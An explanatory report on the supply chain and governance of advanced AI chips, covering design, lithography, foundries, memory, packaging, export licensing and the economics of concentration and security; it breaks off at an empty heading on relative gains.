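# Security and efficiency in the governance of advanced chips and AI infrastructure

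## How AI chips are made and who makes them

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors, and the most advanced chips are used to train and run AI systems. A company buying these chips in 2026 must consider quality and price, as it did in 2015, but also who is allowed to supply the chips and who is allowed to use them.

In 2015, the US government refused to let Intel ship processors for a Chinese supercomputer. That decision affected a few state laboratories, but most commercial buyers never faced such a rule. The rules now apply to ordinary orders from cloud companies and start-ups, and they cover chipmaking machines as well as chips.

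A supply arrangement can be judged on efficiency, meaning its cost, quality and speed regardless of who the supplier or buyer is. It can also be judged on security, meaning who gains power over whom, even where protecting security raises costs. People disagree sharply about how much weight each deserves, and their arguments are hard to follow without knowing how a chip is made, because most government measures target one particular step of the process.

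The chips discussed here are mostly AI accelerators, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Many descend from graphics processors, so the industry still calls them GPUs. The processing power they provide is called compute. The American company Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chip in late 2024. Blackwell is a convenient example to follow from start to finish because analysts have worked out a lot about its parts and price.

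### Design

Nvidia designs the Blackwell chip in California but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers decide which circuits the chip should have and how they connect. Design software then places the chip's roughly 208 billion transistors, routes the wiring between them and simulates the result, so that engineers can find errors before anyone pays for a production run. Three firms sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but grew out of a company in Oregon.

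Some designers split the work with another company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that Google plans the overall architecture of its accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while the American chip company Broadcom turns the plan into a physical layout and places the manufacturing orders. Amazon and Microsoft have worked in a similar way with Marvell, another American firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Broadcom and Marvell together hold roughly 95% of this co-design business.

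Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026, and Google chips 25.4%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Other designers, including AMD and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China, accounted for the remaining 12% or so.

Those percentages are based on "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications, and most of its estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two.

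Nvidia accounted for 55% of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and Chinese vendors accounted for 41%. Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards, well ahead of the other Chinese vendors. These figures come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. They count weak and strong cards equally, so the 41% share is probably a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese firms supplied.

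### Lithography and fabrication

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or add material following the pattern. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer features, which fit more transistors in the same space. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin to turn them into a glowing plasma.

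The Dutch company ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines and describes the technology as "unique to ASML". The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon tried to develop EUV machines but gave up because of the difficulty and expense, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all buy from ASML, so both the processor in a Blackwell and the memory beside it come from its customers. ASML in turn relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, which puts its sales at €32.7 billion.

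Nikon and Canon also sell the older DUV machines, and in July 2026 China began mass-producing its own version of the more capable "immersion" type, according to a single source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). China has EUV prototypes but no commercial product. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, contrasts Beijing's talk of a breakthrough with the Dutch company's lead. This autumn, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, which is only one part of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to bring it to market.

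A fab without EUV can still draw quite fine patterns if it exposes the same layer several times with DUV light, a technique called multiple patterning. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes its most advanced chips this way. The extra passes slow production and introduce more errors, so each wafer yields fewer working chips and each working chip costs more.

Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the Blackwell with a 4-nanometre-generation process. Labels like "4 nm" and "2 nm" once gave the size of a part of the transistor, but now mostly indicate the generation, or node, with smaller numbers for newer and denser processes.

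TSMC took 75% of pure-foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Those figures cover every node, including the older ones used for chips in cars and washing machines. TSMC's share is higher at the leading edge, where an often repeated estimate puts it around 90%. That estimate is some years old and predates recent competition. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, at least a quarter ahead of TSMC. Samsung's early start has not yet won it much business, and Counterpoint Research thinks its prospects for advanced orders depend on yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work.

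Some estimates of TSMC's market share are much lower. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects it to be 44% in 2026. IDC's definition of the industry, "Foundry 2.0", includes manufacturers that make chips to their own designs, which makes the total larger and TSMC's share smaller.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up delivery by stacking very thin memory chips, connecting them vertically, and placing the stack right next to the processor. It is a premium form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The amount of memory also matters a great deal for AI. The main difference between Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, is that the memory increased from 80 to 141 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that this memory costs $10 to $20 a gigabyte.

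Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The shares total 101% because of rounding. This ranking changes faster than the one for foundries. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. China's CXMT increased its share of ordinary DRAM from 4% to 10% over the same year, but it is not listed among the HBM suppliers.

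Packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, with wiring dense enough for them to behave almost like one chip. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method it calls CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Packaging capacity now helps determine how many accelerators can be made. Demand for advanced packaging exceeded supply through the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month, by Zeng's figures. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that packaging now limits memory performance more than the memory chips themselves do. Some orders that TSMC cannot fit in go to specialist packaging firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

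The revenue from a finished Blackwell chip is unevenly divided. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, the main early version, costs about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Taiwanese, Korean and other suppliers share the production cost as revenue, and Nvidia keeps most of the difference.

Few customers buy a single accelerator. Assemblers build them into servers, typically eight to a machine, or into racks that link 72 Blackwells with ordinary processors, cooling and fast cabling. One estimate puts the price of such a rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, another at $2.6 million. Nvidia sells some complete systems, but the American companies Dell and Supermicro assemble many, as do Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, which have plants in several countries. Export rules for chips also cover the machines that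 contain them, because a Blackwell may cross more than one border inside another company's computer.

### Data centres and rental

The servers go into a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Because of overheads, an AI data centre typically draws about twice the power that its chips are rated for. American companies lead in owning AI compute, as they do in chip design. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though Epoch's data on other owners has gaps.

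Many users of AI chips don't own them but rent processing time from cloud providers, by the hour or under contracts lasting years. They connect over a network, so they can be on another continent. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026) and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

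When a chip is rented out, the company that owns it, the country where it is located and the people who use it may have no connection to one another. Using chips in a data centre over a network, without owning or importing them, is called remote access. A rule about who may buy a chip therefore does not automatically determine who may use it.

### The bodies that license the trade

In the United States, the main authority on export controls is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them. BIS keeps a list of controlled items with technical descriptions. Exporting a listed item may require a licence, which is government permission to send it to a given place or user, or for a given use. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and the defence, state and energy departments can review the application. The regulations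 often set out in advance how BIS will treat an application. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will probably refuse the licence, and "case-by-case review" means the outcome is open.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination, so the US regulations sort countries into lettered groups. Group A consists largely of US allies and other members of international export-control arrangements. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about national security or the spread of weapons, including China. Group E contains the states that face the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The groups have numbered subdivisions, and a country can belong to several. A chip that a Dutch company can import without a licence may need one if the buyer is Chinese.

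BIS makes many of its chip rules as interim final rules. A US agency normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments and only then issues a binding rule. An interim final rule becomes binding before the agency collects comments, and the agency may revise it afterwards. BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China this way in October 2022. This prevents buyers from stockpiling while officials deliberate, but a firm may have only days to find out whether an existing order is still legal.

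Other governments license the steps that happen on their own territory. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs decides whether ASML may export its controlled machines. It has not allowed EUV sales to China, but many DUV machines still go there, and China accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has controlled exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Since June 2025, Taiwan's International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, has required exporters to get a licence before supplying Huawei or SMIC.

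China's Ministry of Commerce similarly controls exports of some raw materials. Since August 2023, Chinese exporters have needed a licence from the ministry to ship gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In April 2025 the ministry added several rare earth elements, some of which are used in the strong magnets in precision machinery.

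## Why cost minimisation concentrated production in a few places

Governments wrote most of the licensing rules for AI chips in the past few years, when TSMC already made most of the world's advanced processors and ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. Those positions grew out of some forty years in which companies mostly bought from whoever offered the best product for the money.

Buying this way follows an efficiency logic. For chips, the case for letting production gather in a few places goes roughly like this:

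1. Costs fall when firms and countries specialise.
2. A chip factory has huge fixed costs, so one busy factory makes cheaper chips than two half-empty ones.
3. Manufacturers improve with practice, so the firm that has made the most chips tends to make them best.
4. Under open trade, buyers everywhere can order from that firm and share the gain.

Specialisation, scale and practice explain why production concentrates. Without open trade, though, a country with no chip factories would have little reason to welcome this concentration.

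### Specialisation

A country has a comparative advantage in an activity if it gives up less of other things to do it than another country would, even if the other country is better at that activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour an American worker can produce either $50 of chip design or $10 of chip assembly, while a worker in Hong Kong can produce either $2 of design or $5 of assembly. The American is better at both, but each dollar of assembly costs the American $5 of lost design work and the Hong Kong worker only 40 cents, so it is cheaper to assemble in Hong Kong.

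In 1961, Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chip firm, began sending finished wafers to Hong Kong, where workers cut them up and packaged the chips. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, describes how other American firms then moved this labour-intensive step to Asia through the 1960s and early 1970s. Moving it was easier because chips are worth a lot and weigh little, so flying them across the Pacific adds hardly anything to the price.

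### Fixed costs and scale

The most advanced fabs cluster too, but cheap labour doesn't explain this because most of a fab's cost is equipment. By 2020 a cutting-edge fab could cost more than $10 billion. Bown also reports that chip firms typically spend over 10% of their annual sales on equipment and another 10% or more on research. Firms have to pay most of this however many wafers they make.

This simplified example again uses invented numbers. A fab has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and can make 500,000 wafers a year. Each wafer costs another $6,000 in inputs such as materials and power. Buyers want 500,000 wafers in total.

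| | One fab | Two fabs splitting the same demand |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per fab | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Fixed cost per wafer | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Variable cost per wafer | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost per wafer | $14,000 | $22,000 |
| Industry's yearly cost | $7 billion | $11 billion |

The second fab adds $4 billion a year in costs but no extra wafers. If the two fabs belong to rivals, the one that wins more orders can cut its price and then take the other's orders too.

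However, if demand doubles to a million wafers, both fabs fill up and each makes wafers for $14,000 again. Economies of scale within a single fab therefore explain concentration only while the market is small, and TSMC has needed many fabs for a long time. In a larger market, one company keeps the advantage because it can use the same research in every fab it owns and because it accumulates experience.

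### Learning by doing

Economists measure the effect of experience on cost with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time a firm's total past output doubles. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average rate of 20% across seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. At that rate, if a firm's thousandth wafer costs $10,000, its two-thousandth costs $8,000 and its eight-thousandth about $5,100.

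A newcomer can learn from its competitors' production, but more slowly than from its own. Irwin and Klenow found that firms learned three times as much from making one more unit themselves as from another firm making one more. Firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues estimated a similar rate, about 22%, for chips other than memory, using some 17,000 survey responses from chip designers about wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. They also found that experience with one generation of chips lowers a foundry's costs on other generations, which gives the current leader a head start on the next process. The exact numbers are uncertain because the economists had to infer foundries' costs from prices and knew which country each wafer came from but not which company.

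Engineers raise yield by finding and fixing the causes of defects, not by practice alone. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some of what engineers learn is specific to the plant where they developed the process, and that a firm loses part of this knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. This is one reason a company can't copy its best fab in another country and expect the same results at once.

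The firm with the most experience has the lowest costs, so it wins more orders and gains still more experience. It also has a reason to charge less today than it otherwise would, because each extra order lowers the cost of making its future chips.

### Open trade

Governments made it easier to buy from distant suppliers by cutting tariffs on a range of technology products under the Information Technology Agreement of 1997. China and Taiwan joined the agreement shortly after they entered the World Trade Organization, in 2001 and 2002 respectively. *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023) cites an industry executive as saying that the parts and materials in a typical finished chip may cross national borders hundreds of times. Even a small tariff at each crossing would add up.

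But low tariffs don't guarantee that buyers get the savings, because when few suppliers remain, they can keep the savings or agree to raise prices. By the early 2000s four companies supplied about 80% of the world's DRAM, and the US Justice Department was investigating them for price fixing that had hurt computer makers such as Dell and Apple. Three of them, Samsung, Hynix and Infineon, pleaded guilty and paid fines. So the fourth premise holds only if there is competition as well as open borders, and the first three tend to reduce competition.

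### How design separated from manufacturing

In the early 1980s a company that wanted to sell chips generally had to make them. Intel and Texas Instruments ran their own fabs, as did IBM, which used its chips in its own computers. The break with this model came largely from Taiwan, where Morris Chang had a few days to write the business plan for what became TSMC.

Morris Chang had spent decades as an executive in the American chip industry before he moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run a state research institute. Within weeks a minister, K.T. Li, asked him to plan a semiconductor company. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he recalls that Taiwan had almost no strength in research, circuit design, marketing or patents, but some potential in manufacturing. He therefore proposed a company that would only manufacture chips its customers had designed, which he calls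 "the least evil choice".

The industry disliked the idea because there were hardly any customers for it. Established chip companies would send a foundry only the work they had no room for, or products that were losing money. But Chang had met many designers who wanted to start their own firms and couldn't raise the money for a fab. He says he "only hoped" that they would become a big market and didn't foresee it.

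TSMC opened in 1987 with technology that was, by Chang's account, two and a half generations behind the leaders. It lost money that year and again in 1990. The few design-only ("fabless") firms of the time still sent their work to Japanese manufacturers, whom they trusted more. TSMC grew quickly from about 1991, as the number of fabless firms rose from fewer than a hundred to around a thousand by 2007. A foundry could pool their orders to keep its machines busy, which a small company with its own fab could not do.

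American-based firms made 65% of fabless sales in 2019, according to Bown, but Diamond and colleagues put the US share of world chip fabrication at about 12%, down from 37% in the 1990s. Hundreds of companies each decided where to place their orders, and many chose the same places, without any government choosing the overall outcome.

### How firms coordinate suppliers they don't own

A fabless company needs another company to make its chip exactly right, but it can't give orders to that company's engineers. *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon, 2005) is the best-known account of how companies manage such relationships. A value chain is the whole sequence of activities that turns an idea into a finished product, and the lead firm, usually a big buyer or brand owner, organises it. According to the theory, the kind of relationship a lead firm has with its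 suppliers depends on how complex the job is, whether the lead firm can write its requirements down, and how capable the suppliers are.

| Relationship | Complex job? | Easy to specify? | Capable suppliers? | How firms coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | Yes | Yes | The buyer compares prices and orders |
| Modular | Yes | Yes | Yes | The supplier works from detailed specifications |
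| Relational | Yes | No | Yes | The firms solve problems together and come to rely on each other |
| Captive | Yes | Yes | No | The buyer closely supervises a dependent supplier |
| Hierarchy | Yes | No | No | The firm does the job itself |

Chipmaking in the early 1980s was mostly of the hierarchy type. Foundries moved it towards the modular type by giving customers design rules, which list the shapes and spacings the factory can reliably print. A designer who follows the rules doesn't need to know much about how the factory works.

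At the leading edge, the link between foundry and customer is closer to the relational type. The design rules for a new process are still changing while customers develop chips for it, so engineers from both companies have to work together. This improves the chips but makes suppliers harder to replace. To move Blackwell to Samsung, Nvidia would have to rework the design for Samsung's process and wait for yields to rise.

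The theory fits the chip industry imperfectly. It assumes that the lead firm holds most of the power, but a supplier like TSMC, with 75% of foundry revenue, can turn customers away. It also focuses on pairs of companies, so it mostly leaves out third parties, such as a government that can forbid a deal.

### What governments contributed

Governments did much to determine which suppliers firms could choose from. The American military bought 72% of all integrated circuits made in 1965, when few others could afford them, which gave manufacturers their early practice. The military also made its contractors share technology.

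Taiwan's government licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1975 and spent years developing it in a public laboratory. It later put about $100 million into TSMC, whose founder, Morris Chang, could find only one other significant investor, the Dutch company Philips. South Korea named semiconductors as a strategic product in its 1977–1981 development plan, protected its home market, and paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983 with a licence from Micron.

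The United States also intervened on behalf of its own producers. Japanese firms had taken about three-quarters of the DRAM market by 1986, and American chipmakers accused them of selling below a fair price. In an agreement that year, Japan promised to stop such sales. In a secret side letter, it also accepted an American expectation that US firms would reach 20% of the Japanese market within five years. When little changed, the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Japan's government then persuaded its firms to cut output.

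Memory prices rose so steeply that American computer makers campaigned against the agreement and got its pricing provisions removed in 1991, as Irwin recounts in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. The higher prices also helped new producers enter the market. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from about 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, although a change in customs categories makes the comparison inexact. By 1998 Korean manufacturers had overtaken Japan's in DRAM, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Bown thinks the agreement "arguably accelerated" Korea's entry, and later Taiwan's. Samsung already had its licence, so it would probably have entered anyway, but perhaps more slowly.

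The US government also worried about security. In 1987 the Reagan administration blocked the Japanese company Fujitsu from buying Fairchild, the firm that had pioneered assembly in Hong Kong. The CIA and the Defense Department had warned about losing critical technology, according to *Semiconductors at the Intersection of Geoeconomics, Technonationalism, and Global Value Chains*.

This history weakens the simplest efficiency argument, that each country does what it is naturally suited to. In 1975 Taiwan had no apparent comparative advantage in wafers. Public money and foreign licences started its industry, and decades of practice then made it the cheapest place to produce them. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They add that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies in the Cold War,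 with better access to that technology than China had.

Subsidies explain only part of this concentration. China has supported its chip industry for decades without reaching the frontier. TSMC had to win its customers' orders every year, and no subsidy could have kept those customers if its chips had been late or faulty. It seems that governments got a few companies started, and that scale and learning then decided which ones pulled ahead.

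### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

The $14,000 price in the fab illustration covers the manufacturer's costs but not what buyers would lose if the only fab shut down. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of losing a full year's output. Keeping the second fab costs $4 billion a year, so it is worth having only if the lost year would cost society more than $80 billion. A loss that large is possible for a chip used in cars, phones and hospital equipment. But a buyer who pays extra for a spare source also protects rivals who pay nothing, so firms may buy too little protection.

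The chip shortage that began in 2020 suggested that firms had bought little protection against supply disruptions. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed early in the pandemic, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, which people working at home were buying in large numbers. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, but the capacity was no longer available, and car plants stopped because they lacked parts that often cost a few dollars.

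The U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) surveyed chip producers and users in late 2021 and received more than 150 responses. Median demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. Existing fabs were running at full capacity, and the department warned that a disruption of a few weeks at a foreign plant could shut down an American factory.

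These figures cover the products that respondents chose to highlight, presumably the scarce ones, so they probably exaggerate how thin stocks were overall. The department was also asking Congress for $52 billion to support domestic chip production at the time. Still, the drop is too big to dismiss, and it suggests that many companies had assumed they could always reorder chips.

It is less clear whether geographic concentration caused the shortage. Many of the scarcest products were older, simpler chips, which are made by more companies in more countries. Spreading the same number of fabs around the world would not have produced more chips. Spare capacity or bigger stockpiles would have helped, wherever they were, but cost minimisation discourages both because idle machines and full warehouses cost money.

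Politics probably made the chip shortage somewhat worse. Chinese companies were stockpiling chips in 2020 as the United States tightened export restrictions on Huawei, and in December it restricted sales to SMIC as well. Some of the customers competing for scarce chips were therefore already buying extra in case they were cut off.

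## Two security worries: being cut off and arming a rival

The Chinese companies that stockpiled chips in 2020 had a different security worry from the US government's. They feared being cut off, while the US government feared what Huawei and SMIC might do with American technology.

Buyers worry about dependence risk, the danger that a supplier, or a state with power over it, will cut them off. Sellers' governments worry about capability transfer, the gain in military or technological strength that a sale gives a rival. A country that both buys and sells, such as the United States, has both worries.

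The two worries call for different measures. A buyer who fears being cut off wants more suppliers, or failing that a stockpile, and has little reason to care who else those suppliers serve. A government that fears arming a rival wants fewer buyers, and extra suppliers make this harder to achieve because every one of them has to refuse to sell to the rival.

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines leaves TSMC, Intel and Samsung vulnerable, since a long stoppage at this one Dutch company would hold up all three. The monopoly also makes it easier for a government to keep EUV machines out of China, since only the Dutch licensing authority has to agree. If Canon and Nikon had succeeded with EUV, chipmakers would be safer from a cut-off, but China would be harder to exclude.

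Some laws address both worries. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for building chip plants in the United States, which reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. It also restricted what companies that took the money could produce in China, which limits how much chipmaking capability they transfer there.

### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished two ways trade makes a state more powerful. The "supply effect" is that a state obtains the goods it would need in a war, for instance by stockpiling them or by buying from countries it can rely on. The "influence effect" is that a state gains power over its trading partners because it could stop trading with them.

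Stopping trade hurts both sides, so influence depends on which side would be hurt more. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Germany could have ended this trade with little harm to itself, but the loss would have been disastrous for Bulgaria.

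Germany also tended to pay its smaller partners well, which made it harder for them to leave because they would have lost more by switching. In Hirschman's account, then, a partner's gains from trade give the other side its leverage. This complicates the efficiency logic, because the better TSMC's chips are compared with everyone else's, the more a customer stands to lose without them.

Economists now use a similar test to identify a chokepoint. Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026) gives the conditions as a dominant share of an input and a lack of good alternatives to it. Political scientists call the deliberate use of such positions weaponised interdependence. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees modern counterparts of the supply effect in friend-shoring, efforts to become self-sufficient in chips, and rare earth stockpiles.

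Bulgaria depended on Germany as a customer as well as a supplier. Similarly, China's 16% share of ASML's sales gives Beijing some leverage over the Netherlands. That leverage is probably weaker than one would expect from the share alone, because ASML could sell some of the same equipment to other chipmakers while they are short of machines.

### What it is worth paying for a safe supplier

Protection against being cut off is a kind of insurance, and a simple calculation shows how much of it is worth buying. In an invented example, a cheap supplier charges $100 a unit and has a 2% chance each year of being cut off, while a safe supplier charges $110. For each unit a firm buys in a year, a cut-off would cost the firm $400 and the whole economy, including the firm, $900.

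| Cost per unit | Cheap supplier | Safe supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $110 |
| Firm's expected loss (2% × $400) | $8 | $0 |
| **Total for the firm** | **$108** | **$110** |
| Economy's expected loss (2% × $900) | $18 | $0 |
| **Total for the economy** | **$118** | **$110** |

The firm stays with the cheap supplier and the state prefers the safe one, though neither has made a mistake. They disagree because the firm doesn't bear the other $500 of the loss, which falls on its customers, their workers and others. A subsidy of slightly more than $2 a unit would persuade the firm to switch, and the economy would be $8 a unit better off.

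As with the spare fab, the extra cost is worth paying only if the loss is large enough, in this example more than $500. The probability matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 2%, the economy's expected loss would be $9 and the state would agree with the firm. Much of the dispute about relying on Taiwan is therefore about how likely a war or blockade is.

Many buyers will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a risk. People insure their houses even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because they could not easily absorb the loss of a house. A state might reasonably pay more than $18 to avoid a crisis it would struggle to recover from.

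The $900 figure is also based on many firms losing the same supplier at once. If only one firm lost it, competitors could fill most of the gap, and the economy might lose less than the firm did.

### Do firms diversify too little?

A firm that keeps working while its competitors are short of parts can take their customers and charge more. This gives firms a selfish reason to line up a second supplier, and Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) show in *Supply Chain Resilience* that it can lead them to buy too much protection.

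In their model, every firm makes a different product and needs one critical input. It can buy the input at home, where it costs more but supply is safer, or abroad, or it can pay to set up a supplier in both places. Accidents sometimes knock out a single supplier, and sometimes a whole country's suppliers. Three things separate what is best for a firm from what is best for everyone:

- Shoppers benefit when a product stays on sale, and the firm doesn't capture all of that benefit, so it diversifies too little.
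- Part of a surviving firm's profit comes at its competitors' expense, so it diversifies too much.
- Firms charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them even in normal times. Keeping more products on sale partly corrects this.

The balance depends on how customers respond to prices. If a 1% price rise always reduces a product's sales by the same percentage, whatever the starting price, the first two effects cancel out, the third remains, and the government should subsidise second suppliers. If customers instead become more sensitive as the price rises, which Grossman and colleagues think describes many consumer goods, the second effect outweighs the first, and the government may do better to tax diversification. In their simulations, firms diversified too much when total demand for the products responded weakly to price, and too little when it responded more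 strongly.

They also found little support for a general preference for home production. In the constant-response case, the government has no reason to favour either location. In some simulations, it should do more to encourage buying abroad as foreign supply becomes riskier, because firms respond to the risk by crowding into the home country. This leaves too few products on sale when a disaster strikes there.

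These results depend on what the model includes. Welfare consists of income, profits, tax revenue and the benefit to consumers, so an army running out of chips does not count as a loss. Political conflict can cause cut-offs, but they occur at random, whereas Hirschman's states cut off partners because those partners depend on them. Grossman and colleagues mention Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1976), in which more trade makes a disruption more likely. A tariff can be efficient in that model because individual traders ignore how their own trade adds to the risk.

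The case for subsidies to prevent chip shortages is stronger for chips in weapons or power grids than for chips in dishwashers, because more of the loss falls on people who are not customers and an adversary may choose when to cut off supply. Shortages of chips for ordinary products are costly, but that doesn't show that firms need a subsidy to avoid them. The thin chip inventories of 2021 don't prove it either, since firms may have planned sensibly and then met an unusual surge in demand.

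### Where insurance ends and rivalry begins

Suppose the cheap supplier in the illustration is certain never to be cut off, but the state still wants firms to pay $110. The extra $10 no longer buys insurance. If the cheap supplier belongs to a rival country, however, each order it loses deprives that country of revenue and manufacturing experience. A state that wants firms to pay the extra $10 for this reason is practicing denial, which means withholding goods, services or, as here, orders to keep a rival weaker than it would otherwise be.

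A policy can also have mixed motives. If the safe supplier charged $130, expected loss would justify $18 of the $30 difference. The other $12 would have to be for extra caution, denial, or something else, such as jobs at the safe supplier. These motives are harder to tell apart in practice, because a government can always claim that the risk is higher. At a probability of 3.4%, insurance would justify the whole $30.

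Denial more often takes the form of refusing to sell. Selling chips to a rival does not put a country's own chip supply at risk, so a ban on the sale is hard to justify as protection against dependence. The ban may still make the selling country safer, but only by weakening the buyer, whereas a second supplier protects a country whether or not anyone else is weakened.

American policy moved further towards denying China chips in 2022. Officials had previously allowed China to buy older chips once a new generation came out. *Semiconductor and ICT Industrial Policy in the US and EU* (Donnelly, 2023) describes how the October 2022 rules restricted these older chips too, to hold back China's computing capacity. The month before, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States could no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead and must keep "as large of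 a lead as possible".

Some states build up capacity without a specific risk or rival in mind. Donnelly distinguishes two schools of realism, the tradition in international relations that sees states as competing for power and survival. Followers of Kenneth Waltz expect states to seek self-sufficiency all the time, while followers of Stephen Walt expect them to do so mainly when they perceive a concrete threat. Donnelly matches the European Union's pursuit of "strategic autonomy" for its own sake to the first school and the Biden administration's chip policy to the second.

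### Trade with allies and with adversaries

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) that trade lets a country produce more with the same workers and machines, which frees some of them for military use. The trading firms don't take this into account, so Gowa and Mansfield call it a "security externality", a side effect on the security of people outside the deal. This effect makes a state safer if its trading partner is an ally and less safe if the partner is an adversary.

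They predicted from this that trade would be freer within alliances than across them, and that the effect would be stronger when the world has two great powers than when it has several. Allies in a two-power world are less likely to change sides, so it is safer to help them grow. Data on 80 years of trade, starting in 1905, supported both predictions.

Other researchers had less consistent results. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, tried to explain why, arguing that the kind of alliance matters because a promise to defend a partner gives better grounds for enriching it than a looser agreement does. The evidence thus reasonably supports the idea that allies tend to trade more with each other, but it is a poor guide to how much any one alliance affects trade.

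Friend-shoring fits the theory well because it moves factories and the gains from trade to countries that would probably be on the same side in a war. Export controls fit less well. By Gowa and Mansfield's reasoning, selling soybeans to an adversary also strengthens its army, because fewer of its people have to farm. Yet the United States sells soybeans to China and restricts chip sales. Its officials seem to worry much more about what a particular product can do than about the wealth that trade creates in general.

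### The argument over relative gains

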